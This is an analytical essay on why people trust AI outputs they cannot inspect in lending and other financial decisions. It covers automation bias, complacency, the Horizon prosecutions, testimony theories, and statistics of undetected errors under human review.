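# Why people trust AI outputs they cannot inspect, and what that means for assurance in financial decisions

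## What it means to trust an output that cannot be inspected

Banks, insurers and investment firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to score borrowers, flag suspicious payments and choose trades. They rarely let the system decide alone. An employee usually acts on the output, but usually cannot see how the system produced it. Researchers have studied this arrangement for decades as "trust in automation", mostly with pilots, ships' crews, plant operators and doctors. It matters in finance because firms and their supervisors count the employee as a safeguard, which only works if the employee notices when an output is wrong.

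Suppose a loan officer in a bank branch opens an application for a £12,000 car loan. Her screen shows a score of 540, a pass mark of 600 and a recommendation to decline. She can read the applicant's payslips and bank statements in the same file, but she cannot inspect the model. She has two minutes to decide whether to accept the recommendation or override it and write a note explaining why.

Suppose the recommendation is wrong because someone typed the applicant's monthly income as £310 instead of £3,100. A user who compares that figure with the applicant's payslip can catch the mistake within two minutes. It is a visible anomaly, a feature of an output that a user can recognise as a sign of error without seeing inside the model. But the recommendation could also be wrong because the model learned a pattern from past borrowers that no longer holds for people in this applicant's trade. The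 score would then look exactly like a correct one, and even two hours might not be enough to find the error.

An output is opaque when the user cannot inspect how it was produced, which can happen for three reasons. The first is complexity. A credit model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody, including its builders, can trace in steps a person could follow. The second is secrecy. A vendor may sell the score without disclosing the formula, or a bank may hide its fraud rules from branch staff to prevent leaks. The third is lack of expertise, when the documentation is complete and open but the loan officer cannot understand it. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others. Forcing the vendor to publish its formula, for example, ends the secrecy but does little for a loan officer who cannot understand it.

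The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, the conduct regulator, gives some rough figures for Britain. According to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, third parties supplied a third of all the AI uses in the survey, up from 17% in 2022. Firms can inspect some of the systems they buy, but a bought system is more likely to be closed to them. Financial Institutions News reported that 46% of firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, while 34% claimed a complete one. These answers came from whole firms, which employ specialists, so a branch employee presumably understands less.

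### Trust and reliance

The officer therefore has to act without fully understanding the output. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose definitions researchers still use, describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". For a score on a screen, trust means expecting the score to be good enough to act on, and reliance means acting on it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to action only if time, workload and effort allow.

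Trust and reliance can differ because other factors, such as workload, also affect whether people use a system. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) describes studies in which people reported high trust in a system but still did the task by hand. In other studies, people reported low trust but relied on a poor system anyway, particularly when they were busy. The loan officer could easily belong to the second group. She may think little of the model but follow it because she has to write a note to override it, and a staff survey about trust would not detect that reliance.

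In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat overreliance as a behavior, regardless of what people feel. They also describe it as the consequence of excessive trust, which seems too narrow because they themselves list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system.

Overreliance can mean accepting a wrong output or relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the model is wrong on 20 of every 1,000 applications, and the officer working alone would be wrong on 60. If she follows every recommendation, she accepts 20 wrong outputs, each a case of overreliance in the first sense, but she makes a third as many errors as she would alone. Whether she relies on the model too much overall depends on whether a practical check would have caught some of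 the 20. If a firm counts only the accepted errors, it will blame staff for a fairly sensible habit. Looking only at average accuracy would give it no reason to search for those errors.

Underreliance is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects a correct output or relies on a system less than its accuracy warrants. In an older set of terms, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished use, misuse and disuse of automation. By use they meant that an operator voluntarily switches the automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, and disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse from outside finance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty automated navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.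 The older terms fit the loan officer a little awkwardly, because she can't switch her model off and controls only what she does with each output.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms, and much of the false-alarm problem to designers who overlook how rare the event is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and a system flags 90 of the frauds along with 1% of the honest payments. It produces 90 real alerts and 999 false ones, or about eleven false alerts for every real one. An analyst who works through that queue for a month will learn to dismiss alerts.

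Lee and See's remedy for both failures is calibration, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. They add two refinements that are often overlooked. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or to the whole system at all times. Suppose the credit model is excellent on salaried applicants and poor on the self-employed. An officer who trusted it moderately for everyone would be well calibrated on average, but would trust it too little on salaried applicants and too much on the self-employed.

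Lee and See name three bases for trust: performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). An officer who cannot inspect the model loses most of the second basis, so her trust rests on what she can see of its track record and what she believes it is for. Lee and See note that trust with a single basis can be volatile, so if she knows only that the model has usually been right, her trust is rather fragile.

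### Bias, complacency and two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. A loan officer shows it if she declines an applicant with three years of steady pay and no missed payments because the credit score is low and a number feels more objective than payslips. If the file contained only the score, following a wrong score would be bad luck or bad design, not automation bias. The tendency persists with AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people working with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

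Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. For example, a clerk at an asset manager is supposed to compare the figures that an AI system extracts from fund documents with the originals. After an uneventful month, he compares only one in fifty. If errors are frequent or expensive enough to justify more checking, he is complacent even if the figures he skips turn out to be correct.

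Researchers disagree about whether automation complacency and automation bias are separate phenomena. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey observed that earlier work had treated them separately and proposed a single model of both, centred on attention. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), Romeo and Conti report that the literature is still divided and use the terms interchangeably for simplicity. The distinction is useful in a bank because a log of which files staff opened will reveal complacency, but it won't identify an officer who opened the file, read the payslips and still deferred to the score.

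Either tendency can lead to two kinds of error. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on simulated flight tasks, Skitka distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow an automated directive without verifying it or despite contrary indications, from errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In finance, an error of omission might occur when an analyst reviews only the payments that the fraud system flags, and the system gives a fraudulent transfer a low risk score, so the transfer goes through without review.

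The British Post Office scandal is a real example of an error of commission, though the software was an ordinary accounting system and not AI. TechTarget's *What is automation bias* recounts how the Post Office relied on shortfalls miscalculated by its Horizon system and wrongly prosecuted more than 700 subpostmasters, the people who ran its branches, between 1999 and 2015. It did so despite contradictory evidence and internal warnings about the software. The warnings make it hard to blame the whole affair on a mental shortcut, because an organisation that knows its system is faulty and prosecutes anyway has other problems too. Still, the case closely fits the pattern of a commission error, because people trusted an automated figure over the evidence in front of them.

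### Whose trust

In most of this research, "user" means the person operating the system. A loan involves at least four people who might be called users, and their positions are very different.

The officer acts on the output, but the applicant lives with the result and in most cases sees only a letter. The applicant knows more about his own finances than anyone else involved and less about the model, and he never chose to rely on it. Lee and See's definition of trust does not quite fit lending. They assume that the person who trusts is also the person who is vulnerable, but here the officer trusts the output while the applicant bears much of the vulnerability and the bank bears some.

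The manager who answers for the decisions set the two-minute limit and sees totals, such as the override rate (the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that reviewers change or reject). Parasuraman and Riley's fourth category, abuse, applies to people in her position. It occurs when designers automate a function, and managers introduce it, without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever the machine doesn't do. They add that abuse can promote misuse and disuse by operators. On that view, calling the hurried officer complacent puts at least part of the fault in the wrong place. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on human review of AI output, borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a possible result of such arrangements, in which a person in the loop absorbs the blame without having had meaningful control.

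The fourth person is the assurer, who is independent of the system's builder and user, and who gathers and judges evidence that the system is fit for a stated use. This might be a bank's model validation team or an outside auditor. Assurers can often inspect the model, so they may be inclined to test it alone. A test on historical loans does not show how the officer uses the model's output, though the officer and the model together produce each decision in two minutes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, warns that overseers can miss inaccurate outputs and introduce their own errors. It lists who is qualified to oversee an AI system as an open question.

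### Why better models do not settle the matter

As models improve, the problem shrinks in one respect, because they make fewer mistakes per decision. But reviewers check less when errors are rare and, as Naito notes, miss a disproportionate share of them. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* also describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's argument that the pay needed to keep people checking carefully rises sharply once nearly everything they check is correct.

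The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may struggle to identify. The paper is about AI-written research, so it applies to credit files only by analogy. A global survey of AI in finance, quoted in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, also found that errors become harder to detect as decision-making becomes more automated, though this finding reflects opinion.

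AI outputs also cover more and more decisions. Naito writes the number of undetected errors as *Vp*(1 − *d*), where *V* is the number of outputs, *p* the chance that an output is wrong and *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the error. If a firm makes 100,000 decisions with an error rate of 2% and the reviewer catches half the errors, 1,000 remain. If a better model halves the error rate but the reviewer, who has grown used to good outputs, catches only 30%, the number still falls to 700. If the firm then triples the number of decisions, it rises to 2,100. More than twice as many people now receive a wrong decision as at the start, even though the residual error rate, the share of cases still wrong after review, has dropped from 1% to 0.7%.

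How much volume will grow is less certain. In the British survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* notes that the regulators are working on an updated figure. Naito's warning about review capacity applies to fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone can submit as much as they like. He exempts settings like a hospital with a fixed staff and a caseload it controls. A branch that sees applicants by appointment is more like the hospital, while a lender that takes applications from anyone with a phone has much less control over how many arrive.

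## Reasons for accepting an output without seeing how it was made

The loan officer cannot inspect the credit model, but that alone doesn't make it foolish to accept the score. Most people take a pharmacist's advice about a dose without asking to see the research. The officer might have several reasons for accepting the score, some much stronger than others.

### Believing what one is told

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything a person learns by taking someone else's word. In *Content Preservation* (1993), Tyler Burge argued that a person may accept what someone presents as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason to reject it. She needs no prior evidence that the speaker is honest or competent. Burge calls this an entitlement, meaning her belief can be reasonable even if she could not explain why. He reasons that an intelligible statement normally comes from a rational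 source, and that a rational source is normally a source of truth.

Timothy Levine's *Truth-Default Theory* (2014) describes how people actually behave, whereas Burge's principle concerns what they may reasonably do. Levine, who studies deception, argues that people believe what others tell them without considering that it might be false, until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a clash with known facts or a warning from a third party. He thinks the habit serves people well because most statements are honest. Similarly, if the credit model is right 98% of the time, an officer who accepts every output will also be right 98% of the time, but will catch none of the errors.

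In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues dispute the general idea that people believe what they are told by default. They argue that if listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening stopped being worthwhile. People therefore filter what they hear by judging whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and whether the content fits what they already believe. This takes little effort, much as pedestrians on a busy pavement avoid each other without thinking about it. Daniel Gilbert's group had found that distracted participants later remembered false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues say this doesn't show that people believe by default, because the statements gave the meanings of words in an unfamiliar language and participants had no beliefs to test them against.

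A credit score is rather like one of those unfamiliar words. The model has no manner to observe or motive to suspect, and a single number cannot contradict itself. The officer may notice that the score conflicts with the file, as with the mistyped income, or a colleague may warn her. Otherwise, Levine's theory predicts that she will believe the score, and she has almost no evidence to which she can apply the filter that Sperber and colleagues describe. The two theories differ on human conversation but predict much the same behaviour here.

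It is harder to say whether she is also entitled to believe it. Burge extended his argument to computers in a 1998 lecture on mathematical proof, but a credit model is a less promising case. Human speakers are mostly worth believing, partly because they lose friends or clients when they are wrong too often. A model has no reputation to lose, and only errors that someone discovers can damage its vendor's. The bank eventually finds out if the model wrongly approves a borrower, but it may never learn that an applicant the model declined would have repaid. The default of accepting what we are told therefore seems to describe how people treat machines fairly well, but to justify it poorly. Justifying it requires some evidence about the machine.

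### Reliability without understanding

That evidence need not include an account of how the machine works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain its effects. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek make a similar case for scientific computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, so they propose computational reliabilism, the standard that a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it.

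"Grounds for Trust" (Durán and Formanek, 2018) lists four sources of evidence for reliability. Developers can check that the program calculates correctly and that its results match real-world data. They can also test whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, look at the record of past successes and failures, and draw on expert judgement. A bank could do all of this for a credit model without tracing how the model reached any single score. For example, it could compare predicted defaults with actual ones.

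But the loan officer seldom has any of this evidence. Computational reliabilism doesn't require her to have it, because her justification depends on whether the process is reliable, not on whether she knows that it is. If two officers in different banks see identical screens, one fed by a reliable model and the other by an unreliable one, only the first is justified in accepting the score, but neither can tell whether her model is the reliable one. That may be acceptable as a theory of justification, but it is little help to a bank that relies on its officers to notice when a model is unreliable.

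Reliability also depends on which cases are counted. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of salaried applicants and 11% of self-employed ones, and one applicant in ten is self-employed. Its overall error rate is 2%. A validation report that gave only this figure would be accurate but would badly mislead an officer assessing a self-employed applicant. A record compiled before a recession would be misleading in the same way. An officer who has read the report still needs to know whether it covered people like this applicant, in conditions like the present ones.

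### Assuming that somebody else has checked

An officer without the evidence will probably assume that someone else has it. Her employer put the score on her screen, the vendor has other customers, and a regulator supervises the bank. Each is a sensible reason to think somebody has tested the model.

Medicine offers some anecdotal support for this explanation. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that Marai's team built to predict survival and side effects in head and neck cancer. Clinicians, patients and families around the world now consult them. The team's clinicians attribute this trust to the tools' good performance on large datasets from several international centres. They may well be right, but they helped to build the tools and are guessing at other people's motives.

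Other examples in the article suggest that people will accept a tool without validation if it is useful enough. Marai's group adopted another laboratory tool, for picking out cells in images, without checking its validation, because it did what they needed. Several organisations wanted one of the group's models months before the group had finished validating it. The group saw clinicians unconditionally trust the predictions of a "digital twin", a computer model of a patient, including some that its developers knew were wrong. A branch employee is unlikely to ask for the validation report if researchers who write about overreliance use tools they haven't checked.

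Institutional approval becomes circular when users rely on it and the institution relies on users to catch errors. Suppose a bank's validation team measures a model's error rate at 2% and accepts it because officers should catch half of the errors. The officers know that the team approved the model, so they check very little and catch almost none. The error rate after their review stays near 2% instead of falling to the 1% that the team assumed. The bank then sees that staff accept 99% of recommendations and concludes that the model must be good, which reassures the officers further. Both the bank and its officers have become more confident without checking the recommendations against evidence such as payslips.

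A software vendor could easily argue to a bank that users know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. Marai and colleagues mention a 2026 German case in which the court rejected this argument. The case concerned false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places in its search results. The court found that the reader had no indication that the content was unreliable, and held Google directly liable. The case offers little guidance on liability for credit scores.

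Approval can also lead people to rely on a system they do not trust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about tools that predict reoffending. Many thought the tools were not particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. A loan officer might likewise follow an approved score because the bank would share the blame if it were wrong, whereas she alone would be blamed for a bad override. Better evidence about the model would not change this reason for following the score.

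### Fluency, precision and apparent objectivity

People also judge an output by how it looks. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found in 1999 that people were more likely to judge a statement true when its colour made it easy to read against the background. Psychologists call this ease "processing fluency". Precision has a similar effect. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues reported in 2014 that people assume someone who gives a more exact estimate is more confident.

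These cues help somewhat with human speakers, who tend to round their figures and hesitate when they are unsure. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI output often lacks the delays and rephrasing by which listeners gauge credibility. A score of 540 looks equally exact whether the model was trained on thousands of similar borrowers or on three. A well-written credit memo from a human analyst at least shows that somebody spent time on it, but a language model can produce an equally smooth memo that is wrong about the company.

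Advice can seem more objective when people believe it came from a computer. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and others, in which 84 students read identical reasoning and rated it as more objective and rational when they believed it came from an expert system. They also describe a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024, in which players judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate, and then received advice. Among players who thought their partner was very unlikely to cooperate, 44% of those encouraged to cooperate by advice labelled as AI did so, compared with 6% of the control group. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

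Pearson and colleagues found no such difference when they asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. Every face came with guidance, supposedly from humans or from AI, that was wrong half the time. People who thought the guidance came from AI agreed with it on an average of 48.4 faces, compared with 46.9 for people who thought it came from humans, but this difference was not statistically significant. Both groups judged about 66% of the faces correctly.

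Participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct pieces of guidance and 17.3 of the 40 incorrect ones. Someone who ignored the guidance and classified 67% of the faces correctly, the baseline that Pearson and colleagues use, would agree with about 27 correct pieces and 13 incorrect ones. The guidance therefore seems to have pulled people towards it by about four faces, whether it was right or wrong. These results don't really support Pearson and colleagues' conclusion that people used the guidance strategically, following it when it was useful. Participants who said they had not used the guidance at all also showed a similar gap, agreeing with 29.6 correct pieces and 14.0 incorrect ones.

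In the experiment, people with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. When Pearson and colleagues analysed the groups separately, they found this effect among people given AI guidance but not among those given human guidance, where they also looked at trust in other people. This fits the idea that enthusiasts follow AI too readily, but the evidence is thin. Only one of the two attitude scales showed the effect, and a significant result in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differ.

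Even the reassuring part of this experiment applies mainly to visible anomalies. The researchers chose faces that most people could classify correctly, so participants could check the guidance against their own judgement. A loan officer can do the same for a mistyped income but not for an outdated pattern in the model. Participants' accounts of their own behaviour were also unreliable, since those who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces.

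### The Horizon cases and the presumption about computers

Default acceptance is also a rule in English criminal law, where courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* recounts how the Post Office relied on this presumption when it prosecuted subpostmasters over shortfalls reported by its Horizon accounting system. Like anyone who disputes an opaque output, the subpostmasters had to challenge a system they could not inspect.

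The law used to be stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors had to prove that a computer was operating properly before a court could admit a document the computer had produced. Parliament repealed the section from 2000. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended the repeal in 1997, partly because it thought most computer errors were either immediately detectable or caused by wrong data entry.

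Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that the threshold for rebutting the presumption is low in principle, and that the prosecution must then prove the evidence reliable to the criminal standard. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the defendant needs evidence that is unlikely to be available without access to the system. A subpostmaster could know he had taken no money and still be unable to show what had gone wrong inside Horizon, because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records that might have helped him. In December 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

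Any rule of the form "accept this unless there is reason to doubt it", including Burge's, has the same weakness. It protects people only if those with grounds for doubt can find the evidence and present it to someone who will listen. Training the subpostmasters to spot errors would not have helped, because many of them disputed the figures at the time, and investigators, prosecutors and courts accepted the output anyway.

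The presumption was not the only cause. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, which announced a call for evidence in January 2025, blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It said that changing the presumption could not stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, but if the Post Office had been required to show that Horizon worked, it would have found it harder to stay silent about the faults.

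Reform has been slow. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records an attempt in the House of Lords on 10 March 2026 to abolish the presumption. The amendment would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court saw no reasonable basis for a challenge, or if the court was satisfied that the evidence was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House that France, Germany and India all demand more proof and that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt. He understood that the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Baroness Chakrabarti then withdrew the amendment. Parallel Parliament also records Baroness Kidron asking how anyone could contest an output under the new process without proper access to the system that produced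 it.

No rule change has yet resolved this, and the presumption is still in place. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) show that on 1 May the committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. It approved narrower draft changes, meant to promote compliance with existing law on hearsay and computer records, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The committee's next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the hearsay rules.

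### Deferring to an output that is right

Horizon's figures were wrong, but deference might be objectionable even when the output is right. Suppose the officer judges from the file that an applicant is creditworthy, but declines him anyway because the system is usually more accurate than she is. Suppose also that he would have defaulted, so the decision was correct. Jovchevski and colleagues' argument implies that she has still done something wrong.

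They distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the output without looking at accessible evidence against it, which they regard as a kind of negligence. In the strong form, the person considers the contrary evidence and follows the output anyway. They think deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people on a task that people cannot check. Their criticism therefore does not apply to an officer who finds nothing in the file to contradict the score.

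Part of their objection concerns the officer's autonomy. If she is confident that the applicant can repay and declines him anyway, she acts against her own judgement. If she is unsure, deferring may be reasonable, and they concede that this version of the argument fails. They add that someone who keeps deferring as the system's errors accumulate may be losing the ability to revise her beliefs. An employer that demands a long justification for every override can also lead her to stop seeing herself as entitled to decide.

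Their other argument, which is more persuasive, concerns what she owes the applicant. A person is included in the process to weigh the reasons that apply to this case. If she says that the evidence favoured him but the system has usually been right, her explanation is almost entirely about the system's record rather than his case. Jovchevski and colleagues build this argument from the debate over autonomous weapons and apply it to decisions with grave consequences for people's well-being. Decisions about a mortgage or a frozen bank account probably qualify, but it is less clear that a decision about a £12,000 car loan does.

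The main difficulty is that a reliable score is itself evidence about the applicant. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and others in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI help. In 67 cases the experts replaced their own estimate with the AI's, which improved the result 29 times and made it worse 38 times. With a slightly better system, deference would have helped more often than it hurt, and most patients would presumably prefer the correct estimate however the expert arrived at it. Jovchevski and colleagues allow the officer to follow the score if she has weighed it against the rest of the file and can defend the decision as her own. But if the model makes far fewer errors than she would alone, asking her to trust her own judgement more often could leave applicants worse off.

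## How trust follows the errors that users notice

Whether the loan officer should defer to the model depends on how often it is wrong, which she learns about mostly by using it. But she can learn only from the errors she notices, which may be a small share of those it makes.

### How an unnoticed error becomes a success

When a reviewer receives a model's score for an application, she looks over the screen and the file for anything odd. If she finds nothing, she accepts the score and, without thinking much about it, counts the case as one the model got right. She then trusts the model a little more and checks the next score a little less carefully. A wrong score that looks normal therefore raises her trust as much as a correct one does.

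*Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes two feedback loops. In the positive loop, correct advice raises trust, people who trust more check less, and the effort they save rewards them as long as nothing goes wrong. In the negative loop, a failure lowers trust and people start checking again, but this can happen only if somebody notices the failure. A loan officer who notices very few failures may therefore check less and less, however often the model is wrong.

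Prompt feedback would correct her, but Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, point out that feedback often comes late, as with long-term investments, or never comes because the decision prevents it. A college cannot find out how a student it rejected would have done. Similarly, a bank cannot find out whether an applicant it declined would have repaid the loan.

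Without feedback, people tend to judge advice by whether they agree with it. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) showed this in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*. In their experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second, said which contained more, heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, and then gave a final answer. Two advisers were right about 80% of the time and two about 60%. The experimenters separately varied how often each adviser agreed with the participant.

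Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and they trusted the accurate advisers more. The other half heard no tone. They trusted advisers who agreed with them more, but rated accurate and inaccurate advisers about the same. Even so, the accurate advisers influenced their answers somewhat more than the inaccurate ones did.

Agreement can help an officer judge how accurate a model is. Suppose the officer is right with probability *a* on a yes-or-no question and the model is right with probability *b*. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). An officer who is right 70% of the time would agree with a 90% accurate model on 66% of cases and with a 60% accurate model on 54%, and so would trust the more accurate model more.

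A loan officer who tests a credit model against her own judgement won't catch the mistakes they share. A model trained on the bank's past decisions may undervalue self-employed applicants for much the same reasons as she does. Each time they both make that mistake, she will count their agreement in the model's favour.

Lu and Yin found a similar habit when the adviser was a machine. They asked people recruited online to use a model's help to predict whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Earlier volunteers had felt sure of their answers on the first 20 cases, and the model matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. The level of agreement in those cases affected how far people followed the model in the next ten. In a second experiment, the researchers revealed the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases. People then relied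 mostly on that figure, and agreement no longer had much effect. Honestly reporting a model's accuracy therefore seems able to reduce people's reliance on agreement, provided somebody has measured that accuracy on similar cases.

### What a run of clean cases can show

A long run without a visible error is still some evidence of reliability, and a rule from medical statistics can quantify it. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that zero complications in *n* operations does not mean zero risk. The 95% upper bound on the true complication rate is about 3/*n*, a formula they credit to Hanley and recommend when *n* is above 30.

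If the model is wrong on a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* correct outputs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 outputs with no error, the officer could be 95% confident that the model is wrong on at most 1% of cases.

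That holds only if she would have noticed every error. A loan officer can overlook a wrong score far more easily than a surgeon can overlook a patient's death. She is more like a vet who has to decide whether a herd is free from an infection, using a test that misses some infected animals. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, give the chance of detecting at least one case as 1 − (1 − *p* × *Se*)ⁿ, where *Se* is the test's sensitivity, the share of infected animals that it picks up.

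In the bank, the officer does the checking, and her detection rate *d* is the share of wrong outputs that she catches. If the error rate is *p*, the chance that she sees no error in *n* cases is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ, and the same steps as before give an upper bound on *p* of 3/(*n* × *d*). If *d* is 0.2, the 300 cases in which she noticed no error are compatible with an error rate of up to 5%. At 5%, about 15 of the 300 scores would have been wrong, and she would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of noticing none of them.

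Vets usually have some estimate of how sensitive their tests are, but the officer cannot work out her detection rate from experience, because her record does not include the errors she missed. If she treats that record as complete, she implicitly assumes that *d* is 1, and in this example her upper bound will be five times too low.

Her detection rate is also likely to change. When *d* varies from case to case, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the sum of *d* over all cases. Say she catches 40% of errors in her first 100 cases and 10% in the next 200, as her attention fades. The sum is 40 + 20 = 60, and the bound is 5%. If her detection rate then drops to 2%, another 1,000 clean cases add only 20 to the sum, and the bound falls to 3.75%. If she simply counted all 1,300 clean cases, she would put the bound at 0.23% and be far more confident than the evidence justifies.

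An average detection rate can also mislead. Suppose half the model's errors come from typing mistakes, of which she catches 40%, and half from outdated patterns, of which she catches none. Her overall detection rate is 20%, but a clean record is evidence only about the typing mistakes. After 300 cases without a noticed error, she could conclude that typing mistakes affect at most 2.5% of outputs, but even 30,000 such cases would not let her estimate how often outdated patterns cause errors.

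### What it takes to reveal an error

An error's effect on trust therefore depends largely on what would reveal it. Some errors are obvious from the output alone, while others stay hidden until a loan goes bad.

| What reveals the error | Lending example | What the officer needs |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible value | The applicant's date of birth is in 2031 | A glance at the screen |
| A contradiction within the output | An AI-written summary says the applicant has never missed a payment, then lists two missed payments | Time to read the whole summary and compare its statements |
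| A conflict with the user's knowledge | The summary calls the applicant's employer stable, but the officer knows it closed last month | Local knowledge, and enough confidence to act on it |
| A conflict with a source the user would have to open | The model used a monthly income of £310, but the payslip shows £3,100 | A reason to open the payslip |
| A later outcome | The model relies on a pattern that no longer holds for people in the applicant's trade | Months or years of repayment data, which will never exist for applicants the bank declines |

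A sensible bank will use software to reject impossible values before anyone sees them. But this removes the errors that officers would have noticed most easily. The model will appear to make fewer mistakes even though its other errors are as common as before, and officers may trust it more than they should.

Contradictions should also be fairly easy to catch, since everything the reader needs is on the page. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no factual questions, each with an answer from an AI system called Theta. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

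Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation, but lowered agreement only slightly beyond that.

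The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, so some participants would have picked the wrong answer anyway, and the result does not show that seven in ten people overlooked the contradictions. The contradictions also arose naturally in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the explanations were under 180 words and required no special knowledge. Kim and colleagues warn that contradictions may have little or no effect in long or technical text, and credit memos are often long and technical.

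Links to sources, which require users to look elsewhere for the evidence, helped them tell correct answers from wrong ones. Among answers without explanations, adding links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. Explanations without links raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened at least one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Some of that gap may arise because careful people click more. Those who clicked still gave the wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time, although the linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant.

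People behave much the same when they can question the system. In a preliminary study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, with as many follow-up questions as they liked. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but the study suggests that the result with Theta did not occur only because people were shown a single fixed answer.

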